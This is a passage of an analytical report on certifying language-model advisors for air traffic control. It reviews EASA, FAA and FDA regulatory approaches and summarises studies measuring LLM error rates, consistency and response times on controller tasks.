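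| Validated encounter model | Represents real close encounters between two aircraft | Carries over in part; the method is reusable, but the model would have to cover whole sectors and spoken instructions |

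## What do current rules ask of AI advisors, and do they cover language models?

Neither Europe nor the United States has finished rules for certifying a language model that advises controllers. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, has published the most detailed plan for software that learns from data. According to the one detailed summary of its June 2026 draft guidance, the draft would allow language models in less critical jobs. But the formal rules EASA is now writing are based on an earlier document that left language models out. Aviation could also learn from American medical regulators, who distinguish between advice the user has time to check and advice the user doesn't.

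### EASA's levels and the controller's minute

EASA sorts AI systems by how much decision-making they take over from people. EASA (2026) described four levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The examples in the last column are only illustrations.

| Level | What the AI does | Example in air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyzes information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Cleaning up radar data |
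| 1 | Helps a person take in information, analyze it or decide | Recommending a climb to a controller |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it | Sending routine radio frequency changes to aircraft while the controller watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Keeping drones apart with no controller on duty |

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's latest draft, explains that Level 1 has two parts. Level 1A covers systems that improve a person's perception, and Level 1B covers systems that help a person choose a decision or an action. An advisor that recommends a climb is at Level 1B because the controller still decides. If the same software sent the clearance to the aircraft unless the controller stopped it, it would be at Level 2.

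The AI levels measure authority, and EASA accounts for danger separately through the assurance level. A model that suggests a reroute three hours ahead and one that suggests a climb with one minute to spare are both at Level 1B.

A person with formal authority may still be unable to use it. A controller with 45 seconds to read a recommendation, and a dozen other flights to watch, formally decides everything, but in practice she may be able to do little more than accept or ignore the advice. EASA seems aware of this, since it told the conference that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggested that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. An applicant could answer that question only with evidence about people, because the label 1B doesn't show whether the role is realistic.

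### Evidence about data instead of lines of code

EASA addresses the loss of traceability with learning assurance, which means evidence about the data, the training and the trained model's performance on new cases. One use case in its 2024 guidance is software that improves trajectory forecasts by estimating how fast aircraft climb and descend. The estimate matters a great deal for conflict detection. An airliner climbing at 2,000 feet a minute gains 1,000 feet more in two minutes than one climbing at 1,500, and 1,000 feet is the whole vertical separation.

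Suppose engineers train a small neural network on recorded flights to estimate an aircraft's climb rate from its type, altitude and speed. They can write a requirement for the result, such as an error below 200 feet a minute in 95% of cases. But training, rather than an engineer, produces the rule for making the estimate, as a set of numbers that nobody can trace back to the requirement.

Conventional development follows a V, with requirements and design down one side and tests up the other. EASA adds a second V to make a W. In the first V, engineers turn the requirement into a specification for the data, collect and check the recordings, train the network, and test it on flights they held back from training. In the second, they build the software that will run the network in operation and test the network again. The second test is necessary because preparing a network for its final hardware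 often means rounding its numbers, which can change its output.

Much of the work concerns the data. The recorded climb rates have to be correct, and the flights have to represent the traffic the tool will be used on. If the recordings contain hardly any heavily loaded freighters on hot days, the network may badly overestimate how fast such a freighter can climb. The held-back flights test generalization, or performance on cases outside the training data. A network with an average error of 50 feet a minute on its training flights and 400 on new ones has mostly memorized its examples.

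All this evidence holds only under conditions like those in the data, so the developers have to write those conditions down. The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to work and has been tested. For the climb estimator, it might list the aircraft types, the ranges of altitude and temperature, and the longest acceptable gap in the radar data. EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the more detailed operational design domain of its AI part. The AI part's domain can be wider in some respects. For example, engineers may train the network on altitudes slightly above those in use so that it does not fail at the edge of the range.

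According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the two domains in EASA's draft act as a "proxy" for traceability. Although nobody can trace an output to a particular rule, an engineer can show that it was produced under conditions the developers had declared and tested. A simple program can check each input against the limits and withhold the estimate when, for example, the temperature is out of range.

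Stating the limits is much easier than collecting data to cover the conditions within them. If ten conditions matter and engineers divide each into five bands, there are 5^10, or almost ten million, combinations. Many will never occur in real traffic, and the recordings will miss some that do. The developers have to argue that these gaps in the data are harmless.

The methods for making such arguments are still at an early stage. EASA commissioned a research project, MLEAP, on data, generalization and robustness (whether small input changes cause large output changes). EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the project produced a generic development pipeline that puts the W into practice. However, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that how developers should meet the objectives remains an open question, since EASA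 does not specify the tools or processes.

### What a language model does to the W

Almost every step of the first V is hard to apply to a language model. The supplier chose the training text for breadth, not to represent the traffic in any particular sector, and usually hasn't published it. A buyer therefore can't show that the data are correct, complete or representative for the task. It is also hard to test the model on cases it hasn't seen. A scenario based on the Überlingen collision would prove little, because accounts of that accident are almost certainly in the training text.

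The operational design domain is also hard to apply to language models. A program can check whether a temperature lies between two limits, but it is much less clear how to check whether a controller's typed question resembles those in the test set.

Requirements are more promising. The ChatMET weather assistant project produced requirements for a language model, and weather suits this work because many of the requirements can be written in testable form. For example, an assistant could be required to give the visibility from the airport's latest report, state the time of the report, and say when there is no report. An ordinary program could then compare thousands of answers with the reports.

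Those requirements are for retrieving information, and they are of limited use for advice. "Recommend a heading that keeps all aircraft separated" is easy to write down, but testing it takes a simulation of the whole sector because no document contains the right answer. The requirement also leaves out much of what controllers care about, such as whether the solution creates a worse problem ten minutes later.

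### Three EASA documents of different standing

EASA has three relevant documents on AI, and none of them is a binding rule.

| Document | Standing | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) | Published guidance, not binding | Left for later issues |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Formal rule proposal; comments closed in March 2026 | Left for a later extension |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Draft guidance; comments closed on 12 August 2026 | In scope, with limits |

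EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives and warns that it isn't "definitive or detailed guidance". Applicants can use it to prepare for approval until proper rules exist. It applies only to machine learning, including deep neural networks.

This leaves out language models, even though they are deep neural networks. EASA classes them as hybrid AI, a category for systems that combine learning from data with explicit logic or knowledge. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists them there next to neuro-symbolic reasoning. The label fits a language model that calls a trajectory calculator better than it fits the model alone. Because of this classification, a supplier can't simply apply the objectives for image recognition to a chatbot.

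NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment, is the first step toward formal rules. It covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems that use supervised learning, where each training example comes with the right answer, or unsupervised learning, where the program finds patterns in examples without answers. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will later extend the framework to generative AI and to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. The proposal does not cover current language models, because they are generative and their makers use reinforcement learning later in training.

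Proposed Issue 03 goes furthest. EASA (2026) announced it as the last concept paper under its current roadmap and named reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems as the additions. The announcement does not mention language models, but *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, which covers only the opening chapters of the 239-page draft, reports that they are explicitly in scope. According to this summary, EASA would accept off-the-shelf models only under strict limits on criticality and after careful evaluation of their performance. That makes sense because a buyer without the training records can't supply the first half of the W. Approval would then have to rest mainly on tests of the finished model, which EASA would accept only where the risks are modest. A secondary summary is weak evidence for anyone planning a product, though, and EASA may change the draft in response to comments.

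EASA is also developing the formal rules separately. Its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) bases the rulemaking on Issue 02, which does not cover language models, and plans a decision on the general specifications for 2027. A second proposal is meant to adapt those specifications to particular fields. That proposal matters more for air traffic control, because EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists the regulations on controllers' licenses, service providers and ground equipment among those to be amended. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that EASA had yet to respond to the comments on the first proposal and that the second was still to come.

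### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data quality, records, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. They apply to aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that lawmakers must take the requirements into account when they write aviation rules on AI safety components. The supplier of a controller's advisor would therefore encounter them as EASA specifications, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first attempt to write those.

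Lawmakers have since postponed the high-risk duties. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the software firm IntuitionLabs. An air traffic control provider can't determine its own deadline from these dates alone, because it depends on when the aviation rules are ready.

### An industry standard with a ceiling

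Regulators usually state objectives and let an industry standard describe an accepted way to meet them, as DO-178C does for ordinary aircraft software. EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, are writing the equivalent standard for machine learning, which covers both aircraft and ground systems. EUROCAE will publish it as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983.

Slides for SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), presented at an FAA meeting in August 2025, show that the draft of the first issue is limited to supervised learning and to models that do not change once in use. Developers still have to do a hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment calls for a level stricter than C for aircraft or AL3 for ground systems. Those levels correspond to a "major" failure, a significant loss of safety margin. If a wrong recommendation could cause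 a *large* loss of margin, which is quite plausible two minutes before a conflict, even a simple, well-understood network would be outside the standard.

The draft also leaves out human factors, which are the subject of a separate report now in preparation. That division is reasonable, but it omits a large part of what matters for an advisor, because the harm from bad advice depends on whether the controller follows it. The committee had hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but it received about 1,800 comments in the first SAE ballot alone, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026 as the target.

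### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, dated July 2024, is a plan of work, with no list of objectives that an applicant could meet to claim approval. The agency wants to start with low-risk uses and learn from them. It also wants to rely on industry standards where it can, so the limits of ED-324 matter in the United States too.

EASA sorts systems mainly by who decides, while the FAA's most important distinction is between learned AI, which stays fixed after training, and learning AI, which keeps changing in use. Engineers can test a fixed version before release much as they test other software. A system that keeps learning could become unsafe after release, so engineers would have to continuously renew the evidence that it is safe.

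A frozen copy of a language model counts as learned AI. Freezing the model helps with testing, but less than it would for the climb estimator, because random sampling can still vary the model's answers. Many customers also use language models over the internet, where the supplier can replace them. These buyers would need a contract that guarantees the same version until they have tested the next one.

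The FAA also warns against personifying AI, since responsibility should stay with the people who design and use it. EASA more readily uses the term "human-AI teaming" at Level 2. This disagreement matters little in practice for a Level 1B advisor, but it could matter in an accident investigation, because attributing a decision to the "team" would not identify who was responsible.

### Medicine's test: is there time to check?

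The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar question about software that advises doctors. If such software is a medical device, its maker usually has to show the agency evidence of safety and effectiveness before selling it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software escapes device regulation only if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
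- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A program that suggests a blood pressure drug at a routine visit, and shows the guideline and patient data behind the suggestion, can meet all four, but one that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours, cannot. The FDA treats software that gives time-critical advice as a device, even if it explains the advice well, because a clinician in an emergency has too little time to read the explanation or weigh other information and becomes more likely to follow the software.

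In January 2026 the FDA also loosened its guidance on software that gives one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The 2022 version treated such software as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This removes an incentive to pad a correct answer with bad alternatives. Software that gives time-critical advice is still regulated as a device.

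Applying the same test to air traffic control would separate two advisors that EASA puts at the same level. A traffic manager with three hours can check a proposed reroute against the weather forecast and the capacity of each sector, but the controller with one minute can hardly do the same for a recommended climb. The test determines whether the FDA regulates a product, but it does not specify how much evidence is enough, and the agency has not defined "time-critical" in minutes. An aviation version would work better if it used the time budget, which engineers can measure.

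EASA has already proposed something similar for AI tools that approved organizations use in their own work. It told the Asian and Pacific authorities that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such verification, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. It seems natural to extend this reasoning to tools that advise controllers, which would require applicants to demonstrate that a controller can verify the output in time.

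### Approving updates in advance

Suppliers of language models release new versions every few months, and a full approval can take far longer. The FDA has a partial solution, the predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote it into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on its use for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the device's maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and how they will affect benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

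For a sepsis alarm, the plan might allow yearly retraining on data from new hospitals. The maker could release a new version only if that version found at least as many cases as the old one, with no more false alarms, on a fixed set of patient records.

This works well for retraining because the maker knows in advance what will change. It works less well when a supplier replaces one language model with another, which may have a different design, training data and weaknesses. A test set built around the old model's mistakes could miss the new one's. An aviation authority could sensibly approve a plan for small changes, such as an updated library of procedures, but require the full set of tests for a new model.

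### Proportionate evidence and credit for benefit

Most of these schemes rest on proportionality, meaning that the authority demands more evidence when an error could do more harm. The case for this is strong, because if every use of a language model needed the evidence required for a flight control computer, nobody could use one to search a maintenance manual, and the ban would do little for safety. The Lufthansa Group, in partnership with EASA, has studied a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model (EASA, 2025). A mechanic using such an assistant can often check the manual and test the suspect part before acting. Regulators could also learn from such uses how these models fail.

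Proposed Issue 03 would add a credit for "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally been based on the consequences of a system's failures, with no credit for the accidents it prevents. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes how, under the draft, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. The credit would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or reduce the level below a set minimum, and an EASA board would judge each case. The draft also allows for the use of experience from shadow operation, in which a system runs on live data while operators don't see its output.

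One argument for accepting fallible tools is that refusing a useful one also harms people, though nobody can identify them. Collision avoidance systems occasionally cause a near collision, and regulators accept them because they prevent many more. EASA points out that some AI applications reduce risks that conventional methods cannot.

The benefit is only an estimate, however. Suppose a group of sectors has 100 losses of separation over some period, and the developer calculates that an advisor would prevent 30 and cause 5, reducing the total to 75. If the advisor actually prevents 10 and causes 10, there is no gain. Allowing less rigorous development in return for the estimated benefit makes errors that cause losses of separation more likely to go unnoticed, which weakens some of the evidence for that benefit. ACAS X avoided this problem because its designers and EUROCONTROL measured the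 benefit, including the near collisions the system induced, before anyone relied on it.

The credit must also be consistent with EASA's statement to the Asian and Pacific authorities that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The credit keeps the expected level of safety the same but accepts less development evidence for it, so something else has to compensate for the missing evidence.

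To earn this credit, a real-time language model advisor would have to show a measured benefit with controllers in the loop, counting the harm from bad advice that they followed. A high score on the model's own recommendations would not be enough. An advisor at AL2 is too critical for ED-324, but one step of credit would bring it down to AL3, the most critical level the standard covers. The draft standard bases its limit on the outcome of the hazard assessment, which expected benefits do not change, so EASA would have to state whether the level before or after credit counts.

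## How often are language models wrong at air traffic control tasks?

A developer can't show that an advisor has a net safety benefit without knowing how often its advice is wrong. Published error rates for language models in air traffic control run from under 1% to over 90%, depending on the task, the model and what the researchers counted as an error. Most of the experiments test whether a model can understand or imitate radio calls, and only a few test whether it can keep aircraft apart, which is the task closest to an advisor's job.

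### Understanding ground controllers in Singapore

*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 radio messages that controllers and pilots exchanged about aircraft moving on the ground at Singapore's Changi Airport in March 2025. Each model received written transcripts and had to identify the action in each message, such as taxiing, holding position or giving way, along with details such as the callsign (the flight's name on the radio), taxiway and runway.

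An ordinary accuracy score would count a missed greeting as heavily as a missed runway. The researchers therefore asked five tower controllers from Beijing how much each kind of detail matters for safety, and turned the ratings into weights. A callsign has a weight of 1.00, a runway 0.95, a radio frequency 0.30 and a greeting 0.05. The score for a message is

score = *r* × (total weight of the critical details the model got right) / (total weight of all its critical details),

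where *r* is 1 if the model identified the right action. If it didn't, *r* is 0 for a high-risk action such as giving way, 0.4 for a medium-risk one such as changing frequency, and 0.8 for a low-risk one such as a greeting.

Suppose a controller tells a flight to give way to another aircraft. The critical details are the callsign, weighted 1.00, and the other aircraft, weighted 0.65. A model that gets the action and the callsign right but misidentifies the other aircraft scores 1.00/1.65, or 0.61. If it mistakes the message for an ordinary taxi clearance, it scores zero.

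The best average score was 0.69, from Gemini 3 Flash. The score gives partial credit, so it doesn't mean the model was wrong 31% of the time. Under a stricter rule, where any error in the action or a critical detail scores zero, the best result was 0.42, from GPT-5.1. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.25, and the weakest models about 0.09. The strict rule seems closer to what matters on a taxiway, because an aircraft that gives way to the wrong traffic has not followed its instruction, even if it gets the other details right.

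The leading models often got more than 94% of callsigns and frequencies right, but several models found fewer than 20% of the runways. The runway figures are rough because the test had only 68 runway mentions. Still, mistaking the runway is one of the most dangerous errors on the ground, because it can put an aircraft in the path of another that is landing.

Some of the counted errors would be harmless in practice. A detail counted as right only if more than 90% of its words matched the reference answer, so one missing word in a phrase of ten words or fewer could make it count as wrong. The strict scores probably understate how often the models got the meaning right, but nobody can tell by how much from the published totals.

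### Adding speech recognition

The transcripts in that test were clean, but a working system would have to produce its own from noisy radio. When Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini transcripts from each of five general-purpose speech recognizers instead, its risk score fell from 0.45 to between 0.01 and 0.07, and its strict score fell from 0.16 to zero. GPT-4o-mini was one of the older models in the study, and the researchers did not repeat the test with a stronger one. The result shows that poor transcripts can badly degrade every later step, but it is little evidence of how well a specialized system could perform.

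Chung (2026), in *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, built a more specialized system by training a speech language model on air traffic recordings. It got about 1% of the words wrong on clean recordings of simulated control, but 16.7% on real radio traffic with Czech accents. Chung also had the model mark the callsign, command and values in 56 written messages it hadn't seen in training. It marked everything correctly in 21 of them, and again did best on callsigns.

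Chung attributes much of the shortfall to inconsistent reference answers. For example, the model marked "one four knots" where the reference had "at one four knots". This explanation is plausible, and such inconsistency is a problem for certification as well as research. If the reference answers are wrong or arbitrary in several percent of cases, a test can't establish an error rate below that, however good the model is.

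### What extra training changed

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Changi study by most of the same research group, ran a test on 500 American and European messages. It took its weights from the ratings of 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India. It also replaced the weighted average with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the results for the details instead of adding them. One miss therefore pulls the whole score close to zero, and getting several harmless details right can no longer make up for a dangerous mistake. When a model turned a descent to 24,000 feet into a descent to 25,000, the weighted average was still 0.68, but the new score was 0.02. The new score agreed better with controllers' ratings of 200 answers, with a correlation of 0.68 against 0.44 for a standard accuracy measure.

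The study also measured how much models improved with two kinds of help. The first was a longer prompt (the written instructions a model receives) with air traffic rules and worked examples. The second was fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. The table shows the share of messages each model got entirely right.

| Model | Without help | With help | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|
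| GPT-5.4 | 44% | Not tested | None |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 61% | Rules and examples in the prompt |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 58% | Fine-tuning |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 60% | Fine-tuning |

The two fine-tuned models are small enough to run on a single computer, yet they outperformed GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model. Qwen3-8B reached 58% when training penalized errors in altitudes, headings, runways and callsigns more heavily than other errors, but only 40% when all errors were penalized equally.

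Some of the improvement came from learning the answer format. Untuned models often found the right heading but left it inside a neighboring field, where the scoring program didn't count it. Models also made real errors and had persistent trouble with conditions, such as "after RIVER" in "climb to FL350 after RIVER", where FL350 means 35,000 feet and RIVER is a point on the route. If a model drops that condition, its output has the aircraft climbing too early. Even after tuning, about four in ten messages had at least one error.

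A second task in the study was closer to giving a warning. The models read an instruction and a pilot's readback, and judged whether the readback was correct. The researchers had put errors into 700 of the 1,000 readbacks, so a program that called every readback wrong would have scored 70%. Untuned models scored only 71% to 79%. Fine-tuning raised their scores to between 93% and 95%.

The models also had to rate how serious each error was. GPT-4o-mini underrated the seriousness of 46% of the cases, and Qwen-Plus only 5%. The two were almost equally good at extracting instructions, so a test of understanding alone would not have revealed this difference. Fine-tuned models still underrated 6% to 8% of the cases.

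In *SCOPE*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also got good results without changing the model itself. They added a small classifier and gave the model similar past exchanges as examples. This combination classified 91% of readbacks correctly and supplied the right correction for 97% of the faulty ones. Chung cites an earlier experiment in which people judged about 96% of readbacks correctly, but they worked on a different test, and the data behind the best machine results are partly artificial. Chang and colleagues warn that their balanced test set can't be used to estimate error rates in live traffic, where nearly all readbacks are correct.

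### Nine models play the controller

Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, tested whether models could hold a whole conversation. They transcribed the radio calls of a Cessna on a sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay, which gave 36 pilot calls with the real controllers' replies. Nine models then answered the same pilot calls in order. The researchers varied three things:

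- the prompt, in five versions from a few lines to a long script of required replies
- whether the model also saw a full transcript of a different flight as an example
- whether the conversation so far contained the model's own earlier replies or the real controllers'

With three runs of each combination, this made 540 conversations.

The last variation shows how errors accumulate. Each reply becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake can affect every later reply. In one conversation, a model answered "Roger" three times in a row. The third time, it should have ended radar service and sent the pilot to the tower at Hayward. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real ones, the model gave the right instruction for the same call, including the correct frequency.

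This happened mainly with the longest prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely the wording and word order match the real controller's, the models averaged 0.24 with the shortest prompt and 0.16 with the longest. Giving them the correct history improved all nine models' scores with the longest prompt and raised the average to 0.22. It made almost no difference with the short prompts.

The prompt was probably part of the problem. Its rules limit the model's reply to "Roger" for more than a dozen kinds of pilot call, including the one before the handoff to Hayward, so a model that followed them exactly would have missed the handoff. The researchers and a pilot had written these rules to prevent errors seen in earlier tests, which suggests that fixing a model's mistakes one instruction at a time can introduce new ones.

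Correct history also made models invent more. The real controllers had mentioned winds, air pressure settings and other current data, and models that saw these reports began to produce similar ones with invented numbers. The average score for avoiding invention fell from 2.9 to 2.4 on a five-point scale.

### Sounding right and being right

Another model, GPT-5.5, rated 4,500 of the replies from 1 to 5. The replies averaged about 4.1 for callsigns and for brevity, but only 2.1 for the correctness of the instruction. The best of the nine models, GPT-5.4, reached 2.9 for correctness. GPT-5.5 rated only the replies most similar to the real ones, so a random sample would probably have scored lower.

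A human expert rated 180 of the same replies more generously, giving 3.8 for correctness where GPT-5.5 had given 2.9. The expert could see the earlier ratings, which may have brought the two sets of scores closer together. Both raters scored correctness lowest. In one case, the pilot was about to land and a model told him to taxi to the area where pilots test their engines before takeoff. The expert gave this reply full marks for phrasing and callsign, and the lowest mark for correctness and safety.

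The correctness scores were low partly because the models had no radar or other live data. At Hayward, for example, the real controller advised against practice landings because of flocks of birds on both runways, which no model could have known about. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that better prompts have nearly reached their limit and that models need live operational data. They also recommend keeping current models out of the control loop. The first conclusion is well supported, but an experiment without traffic data can't show how often a model with that data would be wrong.

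### Keeping simulated aircraft apart

An earlier experiment, *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (Andriuškevičius and Sun, 2024), gave language models traffic data by connecting them to an air traffic simulator at Delft University of Technology. The model could request the position, speed and altitude of every aircraft, request a list of conflicts, and send commands. It worked through 120 conflicts among two to four aircraft, each of which would have ended in a collision without intervention. No human checked the commands, so the model was acting as an automatic controller rather than an advisor.

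The best configuration solved 119 of the 120 conflicts, and in the other the aircraft lost separation without a near miss. It used GPT-4o with a library of notes on which commands had helped in earlier conflicts and which had not. Without the notes, GPT-4o solved 112, and four of the eight failures were collisions or near misses. The open model Llama 3 70B solved only 62 on its own. In another configuration, it proposed a vertical separation of 500 feet and said this exceeded the required 2,000, a mistake that one line of code could catch.

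The result of 119 out of 120 showed early on that a general-purpose model with the right data could solve such conflicts, but it is a weak measure of reliability. The library held 110 notes out of a possible 120, which suggests that they came from the same conflicts as the test. If so, the model had notes on the answers to most of the test conflicts. The simulations also included no aircraft beyond the few in each conflict, and 120 cases are far too few to reveal rare failures.

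After the main test, the researchers improved the instructions and reran the failed cases, most of which then succeeded. They didn't rerun the cases that had already succeeded, so the new instructions may have made some of those fail.

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) used the same simulator for small delivery drones. At each step a model had to choose whether a drone should speed up, slow down or hold its speed. The researchers wrote fixed rules, used them to label about 38,000 situations with the right choice, and fine-tuned a small model on them. Its accuracy on new situations rose from 27% to 88%.

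They then let the model fly ten drones at a time among others that followed the fixed rules. In three traffic layouts, tuning raised the share of the model's drones that finished without a near collision from between 5% and 20% to between 52% and 77%. That is a large improvement, but still well below 88%. One reason is that a drone has to make many decisions in a row. If it needed five correct decisions and had an independent 88% chance of making each one, it would get all five right only 53% of the time. Another reason is that a wrong decision leads to situations that careful flying would never have produced, and the training examples may not cover them.

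The study can't show that a language model is better than the fixed rules, because the rules supplied the right answers. A developer who already has good rules could use them directly as a deterministic tool, which would be much easier to certify.

### Three kinds of accuracy

The same system can score very differently on average accuracy, worst-case accuracy and consistency. Suppose two models are each tested many times on ten kinds of conflict.

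| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of errors | Wrong in one run out of ten, in every kind of conflict | Always right in nine kinds of conflict, always wrong in the tenth |
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy in the worst kind of conflict | 90% | 0% |
| Chance of four correct runs in a row, for a random conflict | 66% | 90% |

Model B is dangerous if the tenth kind of conflict comes up and nobody has noticed the weakness. But testers can find this weakness, and the authority can exclude such conflicts from the operational design domain. Model A's failures aren't confined to one kind of conflict that the authority could exclude. It may pass a test case on one run and fail it on the next, so a single pass is little evidence that it handles the case reliably.

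An average can also hide a large error. *FLY-EVAL++* (2026), on evaluating flight predictions by language models, notes that a prediction may have a low average error and still be unsafe. If a model misjudges the future altitude of 99 aircraft by 50 feet and of one aircraft by 1,000 feet, its average error of about 60 feet looks excellent, but the 1,000-foot error is as large as the entire vertical separation between aircraft.

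*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines a system's outcomes as consistent if, when it repeats a task, it always succeeds or always fails. Model B is perfectly consistent by this definition even though it gets some conflicts wrong every time, so an authority would care more about whether the system is right every time.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 short questions that are easy for people, in 136 groups of four close variants, and asked 18 recent models each question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers estimated that these five would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in all, for an average of 86% of groups.

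The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter measure. If its errors had occurred at random, the second figure would have been about 0.978^16, or 70%. Like Model B, it therefore mostly got the same few questions wrong each time. Small gaps between models on a single try could become large on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven points behind Astra on a single try, but 29 points behind on the stricter measure.

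These percentages don't apply to air traffic advice. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already failed, and misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, whereas an advisor would probably receive radar data as numbers. People got 91% of the original questions right. But the gap between the two measures matters for any advisor that will face similar situations thousands of times, and a developer who reports one run per test case has measured only the first.

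### How long the answers took

Waiting for a model's answer leaves the controller less time to act, so accuracy figures mean little without response times. The experiments above measured some response times. *AIRHILT* (2025) adds a complete warning system for runway conflicts, in which fixed rules made the decision and a language model only worded the warning.

| Source | What the system did | Time |
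|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, Changi test | Extracted the action and details from one written message | 3.4 to 20 seconds on average |
| Chang and colleagues, follow-up test | The same kind of task, without extra help | Median of 2.3 to 4.4 seconds |
| Ghazanfari and colleagues | Wrote one radio reply | Median of 0.3 to 1.7 seconds |
| Sharifi and colleagues | Chose one drone's speed change | About 0.2 seconds |
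| *AIRHILT* | Gave a spoken warning after a runway conflict began | 7.7 seconds on average |

Gemini 3 Flash had the best risk score in the Changi test but took 16 seconds per message. GPT-5.1 had nearly the same score and took four seconds. The faster model would be preferable for a controller who has one minute, although a ranking by accuracy alone would put it second or third.

In *AIRHILT*, speech recognition took 5.9 of the 7.7 seconds, so a faster language model would have saved little time. An aircraft landing at 140 knots covers about 1,800 feet in 7.7 seconds. Response time also depends on hardware. Andriuškevičius and Sun found that a four-aircraft conflict could take over ten minutes on their university's computers, mostly because the model processed its long input slowly. A commercial service running the same model processed input about 3,700 times as fast and generated output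 79 times as fast.

These figures are all typical response times, but a safety assessment needs the slow ones. An advisor that usually answers in three seconds but takes 40 in one case out of a hundred still averages under four seconds. In that one case, the controller waits for most of her minute before she sees anything.

### Are these fair tests of a real product?

The models in the air traffic experiments are no longer the strongest available. The Changi study used Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, and the two studies from August 2026 went up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In November, Kelly and colleagues tested newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Scores can rise quickly between versions. On their strict measure, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% and its successor 74%. On the 500 American and European messages, GPT-5.1 got 36% entirely right and GPT-5.4 got 44%. Today's best models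 therefore probably make fewer errors than the air traffic studies found, but only a repeat of the same tests would show how many fewer.

Untuned models are also a poor stand-in for the advisor a company would build, which would have fine-tuning on local traffic, live radar data, a fixed input format and ordinary software to check its proposals. The rise from 3% to 60% for one small model shows how misleading an untuned score can be. Chang and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that suitable training data are scarce and sensitive, and that untuned tests reveal weaknesses that later training might hide. Those are good reasons to run such tests, and the tests are fair for a general-purpose chatbot that someone wants to use as it is, but they can't show whether a specialized product would be safe.

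The tests were also easier than real work in some ways. Most used clean text, the simulated conflicts involved few aircraft, and no radio transmissions overlapped. When researchers tuned a model and gave it a harder test, as with the Czech radio traffic and the drones, many errors remained. So it would be a mistake to assume that engineering will remove most of the errors, or to cite an untuned model's failures as proof that it can't.

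A fairer test would have the whole product do its intended job and have qualified people judge the result. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes such a test of two programs, one based on rules and one on optimization. Neither was a language model. Assessors from a controller training college watched each program handle three 30-minute exercises and marked it much as they would mark a student. In one assessment, they recorded an unsafe clearance and six failures to *ensure* separation, which a count of lost separations would have missed because the aircraft stayed properly separated throughout.

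## How do false alarms change the way operators respond?

Researchers usually fill a test set with hazards so they can measure how well a model finds them, but live traffic contains very few. A tool that looks accurate in testing can therefore give mostly false alarms at work, and people who get many false alarms may start to answer real alerts slowly or not at all. Laboratory experiments show a clear slowdown, but studies of working controllers mostly don't, so it is hard to predict how an unreliable advisor would affect its users.

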